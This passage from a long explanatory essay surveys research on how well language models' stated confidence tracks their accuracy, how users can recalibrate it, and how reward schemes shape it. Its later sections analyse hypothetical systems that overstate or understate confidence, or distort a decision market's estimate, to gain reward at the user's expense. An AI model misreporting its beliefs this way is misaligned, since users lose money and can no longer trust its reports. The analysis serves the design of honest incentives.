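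All ten models date from 2025. Accuracy on the exam has risen a lot since then, and Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces calibration figures from February 2026 for older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 45.9% of questions with a calibration error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 on 34.4% with an error of 46, and GPT-5 Pro on 31.6% with an error of 49. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard those figures come from, computes the error from the model's stated confidence as a root mean square, so large gaps count for more than in a plain average. A model that was right 46% of the time and gave 96% confidence on every question would have the same error as Gemini. Asking that model for its confidence would be useless, but a model with an equally large error could still give confidence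 numbers that separate right answers from wrong ones well.

Errors in the exam's answer key add to the apparent overconfidence. FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If even 2% of the answers in some group are marked wrong by mistake, a perfect system would appear to be right only 98% of the time, and a user with λ = 99 would conclude that she should never act.

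### Confidence stated before or during a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) tested whether Llama, GPT and Claude models could estimate in advance their chances of success on 1,140 Python tasks, which they attempted separately. The models had to estimate without reasoning first, since they might otherwise have solved the task before giving a number. All of them overestimated their success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning that their estimates separated successes from failures better than chance. Only the Claude models got better at this as their general capability increased, and most of them still did worse than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

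In a second experiment, the estimates had consequences. Each model received nine contracts in a row, and each contract paid $1 if it accepted and succeeded and cost it $1 if it accepted and failed. It saw the results of the contracts it had accepted before deciding on the next one. Half of the tasks were ones that all the models could solve, and the other half were ones that none of them could. Every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks appeared once, which makes 2⁹ = 512 runs. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable tasks and a share f of the others, its expected profit per contract is

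½h − ½f.

Accepting everything or declining everything earns 0, and perfect foresight earns 0.50.

GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. But AUROC rose only slightly for the models that gained most, and it did not improve for Sonnet 3.5.

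Profit can rise without better separation because a model that accepts nearly every contract hardly uses its confidence estimates. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.7 and the bell curves from before. If it accepts 90% of contracts, it takes 96% of the solvable tasks and 84% of the others, for a profit of 0.06. If it accepts only the more promising half, it takes 64% of the solvable tasks and 36% of the others, for a profit of 0.14. Declining more contracts at random wouldn't help, since it would shrink h and f in the same proportion. The gain comes from a better cutoff on estimates that were already informative, so a user who knew the right cutoff could have had that gain from the first contract.

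Barkan and colleagues also found that each model's decisions closely followed its own estimates, as if it accepted a contract whenever the estimate passed some cutoff. This result and Wang and colleagues' finding that models ignored the penalties can both hold, because the contracts always staked $1 against $1. A model that used the same cutoff whatever the stakes would look rational in Barkan's test but careless in Wang's.

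The third experiment gave ten models 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, and then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Several of them separated the tasks much better when they looked back at their work after submitting it, so the worst time to ask a Sonnet agent seems to be late in an unfinished task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning separated the tasks clearly better at the end than at the first step.

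More recent models are still overconfident about such work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two small models on tasks an agent carries out by typing commands at a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone.

| Model | Overestimate, easier benchmark | Overestimate, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
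| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts on the easier benchmark, so someone who always predicted a 73% chance of success would have had a Brier penalty of at most 0.198. The model's own estimates had a penalty of 0.21. A user who repeated those estimates would therefore have done slightly worse than one who used the model's average success rate without asking for its confidence.

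On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted success with 88% confidence, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B stated only 18% confidence and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its stated confidence is sometimes low when a task is too hard for it.

Suvarna and colleagues also had each model score 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and pick the most promising. On the easier benchmark, a random pick would have succeeded 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6%. Even the most overconfident of the three models has useful information about its finished work, but a user can't get that information before the model attempts the task.

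### What the signal represents

A model might separate right answers from wrong ones only by recognising which questions are hard. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can do more than this. The study used logits, the scores a model assigns to its possible next words before it picks one, rather than stated confidence. When there are two possible answers, the gap between their logits measures how strongly the model favours the one it gives.

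The models answered questions about simple pictures, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. The experimenters fixed each picture's difficulty and varied irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of shapes. The logit gap predicted which of several equally hard pictures a model would get wrong, so it reflected more than difficulty. On the contrast task, Qwen 2.5 7B's logit gap had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the picture's difficulty.

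A stricter test compared the logit gap on right and wrong answers as pictures got easier. If a model weighs noisy evidence and picks the side it favours, the gap should grow on right answers. It should shrink on wrong ones, because the model should get an easy picture wrong only when irrelevant details push the evidence just past the midpoint. The experimenters found this pattern in four models, with one exception among the picture tasks. They also found it when they asked Qwen and Gemma 3 which of two cities had more people. The pattern did not appear on questions about complicated scenes, although the gap still helped to predict which answers were right. The result is encouraging for simple judgements but weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

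A model can have a good confidence signal and still use it badly. The experimenters told Qwen to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and those it kept were right 99.95% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal. Qwen did choose well which answers to keep, but it withheld too many, since 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right. At λ = 1.5, which corresponds to the 60% threshold, Qwen's policy earned 0.12 per question, while giving every answer would have earned 0.81.

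The experiment also doesn't show whether the logit gap accounts for the quality of the evidence. If the gap doesn't, the same gap would correspond to lower accuracy on poor pictures than on clear ones, and a user who had learned to interpret it on clear pictures would act too often on poor ones.

Most users never see a model's logits, and stated confidence isn't simply a report of them. In the June study, Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then asked them separately whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. In the four models without reasoning, probabilities derived from the logits separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

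This difference alone could be misleading, because if a model withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below a cutoff, that confidence would predict withholding perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore took one form of stated confidence, a rating on a ten-step scale, and removed whatever the logit-based probabilities could already explain. The remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting which were right (0.49), so a user who could see the logit-based probabilities would learn little more about correctness from the rating. In models that reason before answering, however, stated confidence did better than the logits in four of seven comparisons, so for these models asking may be the better method as well as the only one available.

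*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more consistent with the models' stated confidence than those of earlier models. This doesn't show that stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, because a perfectly consistent model can still state as much confidence in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

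### Whether asking changes the answer

Good's theorem assumes that asking for confidence doesn't change the answer. Even a small effect on accuracy would matter. If asking lowered the share of right answers among high-confidence replies from 90% to 89%, the programmer's payoff would fall from 0.30 to 0.27.

A user can keep a question about confidence from changing the answer by getting the answer first and asking in a second message. Waiting probably doesn't make the estimate less accurate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds, by altering and blocking parts of a model's internal computation, that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has given it and retrieves that evaluation when asked.

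Asking an agent for its confidence while it is still working may affect the steps that follow. In their software experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the agents that they were being tested on their estimates, not their success, but should try their best. An agent might work differently under such instructions.

The wording of a prompt has a clearer effect on stated confidence itself. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (August 2026) reports that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without making it track the model's internal probabilities any better. A programmer who has learned that answers given with 98% confidence are right 90% of the time should therefore keep the wording of the question the same, because a politer or more urgent version may produce 98% for answers that used to get 85%.

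## Whether the errors can be learned and corrected

A programmer who takes the adviser 98/85 at face value loses 0.50 per case, while one who knows what its two numbers mean gains 0.30. She can expect the better result, as the Bayesian view predicts, only if past answers show how often each number proves right and the system keeps making the same errors. She also has to use what she has learned, which people often fail to do.

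### Recalibrating from a record of scored answers

Suppose the programmer has scored 50 answers from a system that never states less than 82%.

| Stated confidence | Scored answers | Right | Share right | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 85% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 85% |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

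All five numbers are above her threshold of 0.8. If she had taken them at face value, she would have run all 50 commands, gaining 35 and losing 60, an average of −0.50 per command.

The simplest recalibration replaces each number with the share right in its row. With ten answers per row, though, these shares are rough. They make the system less accurate at 95% than at 90%, which is probably an accident. Isotonic regression removes such reversals. Among all rules f that never give a higher stated number a lower probability, it picks the one that fits the scored answers best:

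choose f to minimise Σ (f(sⱼ) − yⱼ)²,

where sⱼ is the confidence stated for answer j, and yⱼ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. To do this by hand, the programmer works up the list and merges neighbouring rows whenever the share right falls. The rows for 82% and 85% merge into 8 right out of 20, and those for 90% and 95% into 17 out of 20. She now declines the first two groups and acts on the other three. That makes 30 commands with 27 right, for a total of 15, or 0.30 per case.

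This 0.30 makes the correction look somewhat better than it is, because she calculated it from the same answers she used for the correction. The last row is also risky for someone with more at stake. A system that was right 90% of the time when it stated 99% would still get ten out of ten right about one time in three, and a user with λ = 99 would then take the corrected number as certainty and act on it.

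Platt scaling needs less data because it fits only two constants, one that multiplies the log-odds of every stated number and one that is added to the result. For the adviser 98/85, multiplying by 1.21 and subtracting 2.50 gives 90% and 40%. Temperature scaling only multiplies, so it can't move a number across 50%, and therefore can't turn 85% into 40%. It is still enough for the programmer, because dividing the log-odds by anything between 1.3 and 2.8 leaves 98% above her threshold and brings 85% below it. A user with a threshold of 45% should also decline when the adviser says 85%, but needs Platt scaling's added constant to bring that number below the threshold.

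None of these methods can make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of the answers in every row had been right, recalibration would have turned all five numbers into 70%. The programmer would then have declined everything, and her payoff would have risen from −0.50 to 0 but no further. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, reports that Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of a set of school science questions. Its stated confidence differed from how often it was right by 0.687 on average. Platt scaling cut that gap to 0.030, but the confidence remained nearly useless for telling which answers were right. Its AUROC stayed at 0.516, barely better than chance, because a strictly increasing correction doesn't change the order of the answers.

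### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, measured how much twelve language models' stated confidence is worth to users with different stakes, before and after such corrections. Their Behavioral Alignment Score uses the programmer's kind of payoff, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and averages it over face-value users whose thresholds t are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A right answer with stated confidence s therefore scores s. A wrong one scores

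∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s),

which falls without limit as s approaches 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is largest at s = p, so the score is strictly proper. Compared with the Brier score, it gives threshold t an extra weight of 1/(1 − t), which stresses users with a lot to lose.

A positive score means that these users do better on average than if they declined everything, but asking may still not have helped them. A user who knew only the model's overall accuracy p could already score p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the value of asking is the score minus that amount. In the standard example, the calibrated system scores 0.44 and a system that always states 70% scores 0.34, so asking the calibrated system is worth 0.10. The adviser 98/85 scores 0.24, so asking it is worth −0.10.

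Wu and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence number together on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical multiple choice) and AIME (competition mathematics). The table shows seven of the models and the value of asking, calculated from their accuracy.

| Model | SimpleQA score | Value of asking | MedQA score | Value of asking | AIME score | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
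| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 | −0.53 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.67 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Grok-3 | −0.90 | −0.96 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Large | −1.09 | −1.14 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 | −1.32 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −5.06 | −5.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.99 | 0.57 | 0.02 | −3.81 | −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.63 | 0.39 | −0.10 | −6.52 | −6.53 |

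On SimpleQA, all twelve models scored below zero, with average calibration gaps of 49% to 84%. On MedQA, all twelve scored above zero, and the best models had gaps under 3%. But the high MedQA scores come mostly from accuracy. GPT-4o was right 91.3% of the time, and a user who knew only that accuracy rate would have done as well as one who followed its stated confidence.

The very low scores depend partly on Wu and colleagues' decision to cap confidence at 99.99%. They needed a cap because a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would otherwise score minus infinity. With this cap, such an answer scores −8.2, which cancels eight right answers given with full confidence. A lower cap would have made GPT-4o's result on AIME much less extreme, though still negative. AIME also has only 60 questions, so its figures are rough. None of the twelve models is among the strongest available now.

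Wu and colleagues then tried three other ways of asking five of the models for their confidence on SimpleQA questions. In the first, which they call self-reflection, they asked for the confidence in a separate step. In the second, they asked for the three most likely answers, with probabilities that add up to 1, and used the top one. The third combined the two. They also recalibrated the original confidence numbers by isotonic regression on 1,000 scored questions and tested the result on 1,000 others. The last column gives the score of a user who knows only the model's accuracy.

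| Model | Asked directly | Separate step | Three answers | Both | Recalibrated | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

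Asking for three answers helped every model a great deal and required no extra query. A model that has to divide 100% among three candidates can't easily give 99% to each first guess. The models' accuracy and their ranking of answers hardly changed, so the gain came from lower stated confidence. Even with this gain, a user would have done better by declining every answer than by relying on the models' confidence.

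Recalibration removed almost the whole loss and cut the average gaps from 61–89% to 2–6%. Scores were then about equal to those in the last column, so asking these models for confidence on SimpleQA was worth roughly nothing to the average user. The correction took few examples to learn. With only ten scored answers, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from −0.66 to −0.07, and with 50 it reached zero. So few were enough because the main thing to learn was simply that the model is wrong seven times in eight, however confident it is.

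### A cutoff with a guarantee

Instead of estimating what every number means, a user can look for one cutoff above which answers are safe enough to act on. Shen's method, called certified deferral, finds such a cutoff and limits the chance that it is unsafe to 5%. The user sets a maximum error rate, which for the programmer is 20%, since at λ = 4 she breaks even when one answer in five is wrong. For each possible cutoff she counts the n scored answers at or above it and the k mistakes among them. She then finds the largest error rate r that the record hasn't ruled out:

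P(at most k mistakes in n answers, if the error rate is r) ≥ 0.05.

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If it is no more than 20%, the cutoff passes, and she takes the lowest cutoff that does.

In the table of 50 scored answers, the group at 90% or more has 3 mistakes in 30, an error rate of 10%. The cutoff still fails because the upper bound on that rate is 24%, which exceeds the programmer's limit. With 5 mistakes in 50, it would just pass. Trying many cutoffs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of cutoffs tried. With 20 cutoffs, the programmer needs about 120 answers above the cutoff if a tenth are wrong, or 27 if none are. A user who can tolerate an error rate of only 1% needs about 600 answers with no mistakes.

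Shen tested eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the ARC-Challenge science questions and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect popular misconceptions. Each of the 22 model-task pairs had 200 scored questions. Three pairs passed at the 20% limit.

| Model and task | Answers acted on | Wrong among them | Payoff at λ = 4 | Payoff without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
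| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 0.13 | 0 |

The two ARC pairs passed mainly because the models are accurate enough for a user to act on nearly every answer. TruthfulQA was the only dataset where the cutoff turned a model the programmer should otherwise ignore into one worth using.

At a limit of 10% (λ = 9), no pair passed. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.2% of the ARC test questions, which is within the limit, but proving it would take about 750 scored answers even with a single cutoff. Even at the looser limit (λ = 4), Gemma 3 12B got no certificate, though it was right on 89.2% of the ARC test questions. A programmer who declined to use its answers for that reason would have given up 0.46 per question. Shen regards refusing a certificate as the correct default where mistakes are serious, which is again the worst-case view. A Bayesian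 would act on less evidence, and at λ = 4 would often be right to do so.

For most of the other pairs, more data wouldn't help. The models' median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% whatever their size, and AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

### When the task, the prompt or the model changes

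The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the scored ones. Shen applied the cutoffs set for five models on ARC to TruthfulQA, and all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on almost half of the answers that were supposed to be safe, so the programmer would lose about 1.5 per answer.

The right correction differs between tasks. On ARC, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97, which leaves a stated confidence of 95% almost unchanged. On TruthfulQA it was 8.94, which lowers 95% to 58%. Fitting a temperature for each task cut Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. It did not help Llama, whose confidence separates right from wrong answers too poorly for any rescaling to work.

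Corrections learned on one kind of task work poorly on others, perhaps because different tasks produce different kinds of mistake. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that models were most confident when they invented facts, with average confidence of 0.84 before answering and 0.76 afterwards, and least confident when their reasoning failed. A correction learned on reasoning problems would therefore be too mild for questions of fact.

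In the easiest case, only the difficulty changes, as in the earlier example of harder questions that cut the system's accuracy from 70% to 40%. The first constant in Platt scaling then stays the same and the second falls by 1.25, the drop in the log-odds of a right answer. The programmer can keep most of her old correction and score just enough new answers to estimate the accuracy. This works only if the system still gives its high number to the same shares of right and wrong answers, which she can't assume.

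Changing the prompt seems to matter less if the user still asks for a single number. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA, accuracy moved by at most four points, median confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, and recalibration again brought the average gap below 0.1. The errors were therefore similar under both wordings, though a correction learned from one may not fit the other exactly. Asking for three answers lowered stated confidence so much that a correction learned from direct questions would no longer fit. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence stated after answering is usually somewhat better calibrated and more informative than confidence stated before, especially in mathematics. Translation does little harm to calibration. *Beyond Calibration* found only minor changes for GPT-5.4 when the tasks were in an underrepresented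 language, and somewhat larger ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual recall.

Users have the least evidence about what happens when a provider replaces a model with a new version, which may be the most common change. The ConfidenceBench results in the previous section imply gaps between average confidence and accuracy of roughly 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 11 for Sonnet 4.5 and 9 for Sonnet 4.6. If all three models were overconfident, someone who kept subtracting 17 points would have made Sonnet 4.6 underconfident by about 8. Shen's comparison of models also suggests that the right correction depends on the model. Using one temperature for all models and tasks left an average gap of 0.157. Using one for each task barely helped, leaving 0.155, but using one for each pair of model and task reduced the gap to 0.072.

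Corrections built into the model may carry over better. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They rewarded it with the logarithmic score of the forecasts a reader would make from the text. The training used one ordinary set of questions, and the improvement held on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, a task the model hadn't trained on. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, left the model unchanged and gave it feedback in a game with a strictly proper scoring rule. They then put a summary of its past over- or underconfidence at the start of later prompts. Across four models and three benchmarks, the average gap fell by 58%. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shifts the model's stated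 confidence by changing its internal activity, which few users have the access to do themselves. It reports that these shifts work across datasets and carry over from a base model to its instruction-tuned version.

A user who relies on her own record can at least keep it up to date. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss a related technique that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, including methods that adjust its threshold as new errors come in. They also warn that a guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for particular kinds of cases, and that guarantees for each kind need more data. For the programmer, this means scoring a few commands of each type every month and starting a new record when the model changes.

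### Whether people make the correction unaided

Most users keep no such record, so the practical value of an AI's confidence depends on how they interpret it unaided. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first tested how well people judge answers without seeing a confidence number. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 with ordinary explanations. By the rough conversion in the previous section, the models' probabilities would be worth about 0.15 to the programmer and the participants' estimates about 0.01.

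Participants also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They responded sensibly, however, to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were better calibrated and more informative.

Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. This result is less discouraging for the programmer, who can decline a doubtful answer. The participants had to choose an answer, so recognising a doubtful one did not help them unless they had a better one.

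Experts who see the AI's probabilities don't necessarily do better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first issued in 2023) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities for each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the assessments of a panel of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help.

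Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI's reply too little weight can waste information but can't make that information harmful. In the standard example, the high number should add 1.35 to the programmer's log-odds of 0.85, and she needs 1.39 to act. If she gives the reply at least 40% of its proper weight, she still gets the full 0.30. Below that, she ignores the system and gets 0. Treating shared evidence as independent is worse, because it can move her log-odds across a threshold when the evidence doesn't justify it. The same mistake led the user with λ = 19 to act on two copies of one opinion.

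Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to the two together.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to measure how much people leave unused. Let R be the best average payoff that an ideal user could get from some information. The value that an AI's predictions V add to a person's decisions D is then

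R(D and V) − R(D).

Guo and colleagues assume that any information a person uses must show up in her decisions. They predict the outcomes once from the decisions alone and once from the decisions and the AI's predictions together, choose the best action each time, and compare the payoffs. If people made the decisions after seeing the AI's predictions, a large difference in payoffs means that they overlooked much of what the predictions contained. In a crowdsourced experiment, Guo and colleagues found that an AI model improved people's decisions more when its predictions held more information that people's own decisions lacked. Decisions also improved more when people saw a standard explanation of each prediction plus one that highlighted this information than when they saw the standard explanation alone or none. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents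 an earlier version of the method, notes that the measured value is what an ideal decision-maker could gain, so real people may gain less.

The programmer can avoid both of the radiologists' errors by using her record of past outcomes to combine her own judgment with the AI's confidence. Before she asks for the AI's confidence, she notes whether a command looks right to her. She then groups the outcomes by whether the command looked right and whether the AI's confidence was high or low, and runs commands from the groups that are right more than 80% of the time. She doesn't have to estimate how much her impression and the AI's confidence depend on the same evidence, because each group's success rate already reflects the overlap. This method requires a few dozen outcomes in each of the four groups.

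## Whether the AI reports what it believes

A record of past answers helps the programmer only while the AI system keeps making the same errors. A system whose training rewards it for the numbers it states may change those numbers when she changes how she uses them. Under a proper scoring rule, a system that is scored whatever it says gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. This is no longer guaranteed if the number it states determines whether it is scored or changes the event it is predicting. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated the relevant assumption in 1956, which is that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event.

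### When the number decides whether there is a score

Suppose the programmer finds out whether a command is right only by running it, and she runs it if the stated confidence is at least 0.8. The developer trains the system on the outcomes she sees. If the system states confidence r and she runs the command, its reward is 1 − (y − r)², where y is 1 for a right command and 0 for a wrong one. If she doesn't run it, the reward is 0.

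Take a command that the system believes has a 0.4 chance of being right. If it says so, she declines and it earns nothing. If it says 0.8, it earns on average

1 − [0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8²] = 0.6.

In the standard example, the system would therefore state a confidence of 0.9 for the good commands and 0.8 for the bad ones. She would run them all and lose 0.50 per case, as she did when she took adviser 98/85 at face value.

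With 98/85 she could recover the full 0.30 by learning what each number meant, but that doesn't work here. If she notices that commands rated 0.8 are usually wrong and raises her cutoff to 0.9, the system will state 0.9 for the bad commands too, because that still earns it 0.51. Even claiming certainty would earn it 0.40. The system gains by stating whatever number she agrees to act on, so she does best to ignore the number, and asking is worth nothing.

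Without the 1, the scoring rule can only penalize the system. If the system believes a command has a 0.9 chance and says so, it loses 0.09 on average. If it says 0.7, she declines and it loses nothing. It will therefore understate every belief short of certainty, she will run almost no commands, and asking will again be worth nothing. Adding a constant to a scoring rule normally doesn't change what a forecaster should say, but here it determines whether the system overstates or understates its confidence.

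The same problem arises in decision markets. Traders revise estimates of how each option would turn out, someone takes the option with the best estimate, and traders earn money for improving that option's estimate. Suppose the market gives command A a 60% chance of success and command B an 80% chance, and an AI trader knows that the true figures are 80% and 85%. Moving an estimate from q to the true p lowers the expected Brier penalty by (p − q)². If the trader corrects both estimates, the programmer runs B and the trader earns 0.0025. If it corrects A but lowers B to 75%, she runs A and the trader earns 0.04, sixteen times as much. She loses 0.25, and because B is never run, nobody discovers that its estimate was false. Othman and Sandholm described this kind of failure in 2010.

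### Checking some of the declined answers

One remedy is to check a random share of the commands she would otherwise decline. If she checks 5% of them and multiplies their scores by 20, a low reported confidence earns the same score on average as if she checked every command. The system's expected score is then 0.76 if it honestly reports 0.4 and 0.6 if it falsely reports 0.8. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the general form, which divides the score by the probability that the user took the action.

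The extra weight is essential because without it, an honest 0.4 would score 0.76 times the share of declined commands she checks, and she'd have to check 79% of them before honesty scored better than this particular lie.

The loss from checking low-rated commands depends on how the user checks them. If she can test a command on a copy of the database for 0.5, each test of a low-rated command loses 0.1 on average, and testing 5% of them lowers her payoff by only 0.002 per case. If she can only check a command by running it for real, each check loses 2, and checking 5% lowers her payoff from 0.30 to 0.26. Users with more at stake would lose far more. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that strict honesty in this kind of scheme requires the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being taken, including options that look terrible. She must also carry out whichever option is drawn.

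Rare checks also make the score noisy. With the plain penalty, the system's score on a 0.4 command varies about twelve times as much under 5% checks as under full checking, so the system needs many more training cases to learn the same thing.

### Paying the AI a share of the payoff

Alternatively, the system can receive the programmer's own payoff, or a fixed fraction of it. Suppose it receives the full payoff and reports 0.8 for a command with a 0.4 chance of working. She runs the command, and the system's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2. If it had reported 0.4, she would have declined and it would have earned 0. A command with a 0.9 chance has an expected payoff of 0.5 if she runs it. It no longer matters that she can't see how declined commands would have turned out, because declining is worth 0 to her either way.

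However, a fixed fraction of the payoff gives the system no reason to distinguish 0.85 from 0.99, since the user acts on both. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a scheme in which the user offers shares in her payoff at rising prices. The system buys until the next share costs more than it expects the share to return, so its purchases reveal the payoff it expects. The paper proves that, apart from some edge cases, every proper scheme for eliciting this expectation along with a recommendation amounts to giving or selling the system such shares.

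The broken rule from before turns into one of these schemes if its constant is 0.16 instead of 1. In general the constant should be t(1 − t). If the system believes p and states 0.8, its expected score is now

0.16 − (0.64 − 0.6p) = 0.6(p − 0.8),

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. For beliefs above the threshold, the honest number is best. In terms of shares, a system that states 0.8 receives 12% of the programmer's payoff for nothing, and one that states 0.9 receives 16% of it for a fee of 0.01.

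This takes little effort, but it works for only one threshold. A system trained with the constant 0.16 has the wrong incentives for a user with λ = 19. It also has no incentive to report accurately below 0.8, where reports of 0.4 and 0.7 both get zero reward, so a user with lower stakes can't rely on reports in that range.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a proper scheme can give an expert strict incentives to report the expected payoff of the recommended option, but nothing else about how it might turn out. The programmer loses nothing, because with two outcomes the expected payoff determines the probability, but someone choosing between business projects loses information about the possible results. Suppose the better project has ten equally likely results and the worse one is certain to fail. Under the form of the Brier score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, an honest forecast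 scores 0.1 on the better project and 1 on the worse one, so an expert rewarded for forecasting will recommend the worse project because its result is easier to predict. With several experts, none may be allowed to sell shares short, or one of them might profit from a bad recommendation.

A user could instead consult two systems, rewarding one for the results of its recommendation and scoring the other on how accurately it forecasts those results. Both would have good incentives. But if she always follows the recommendation, the forecast can't change what she does, so it has no value for this decision.

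### A system that gains from approval

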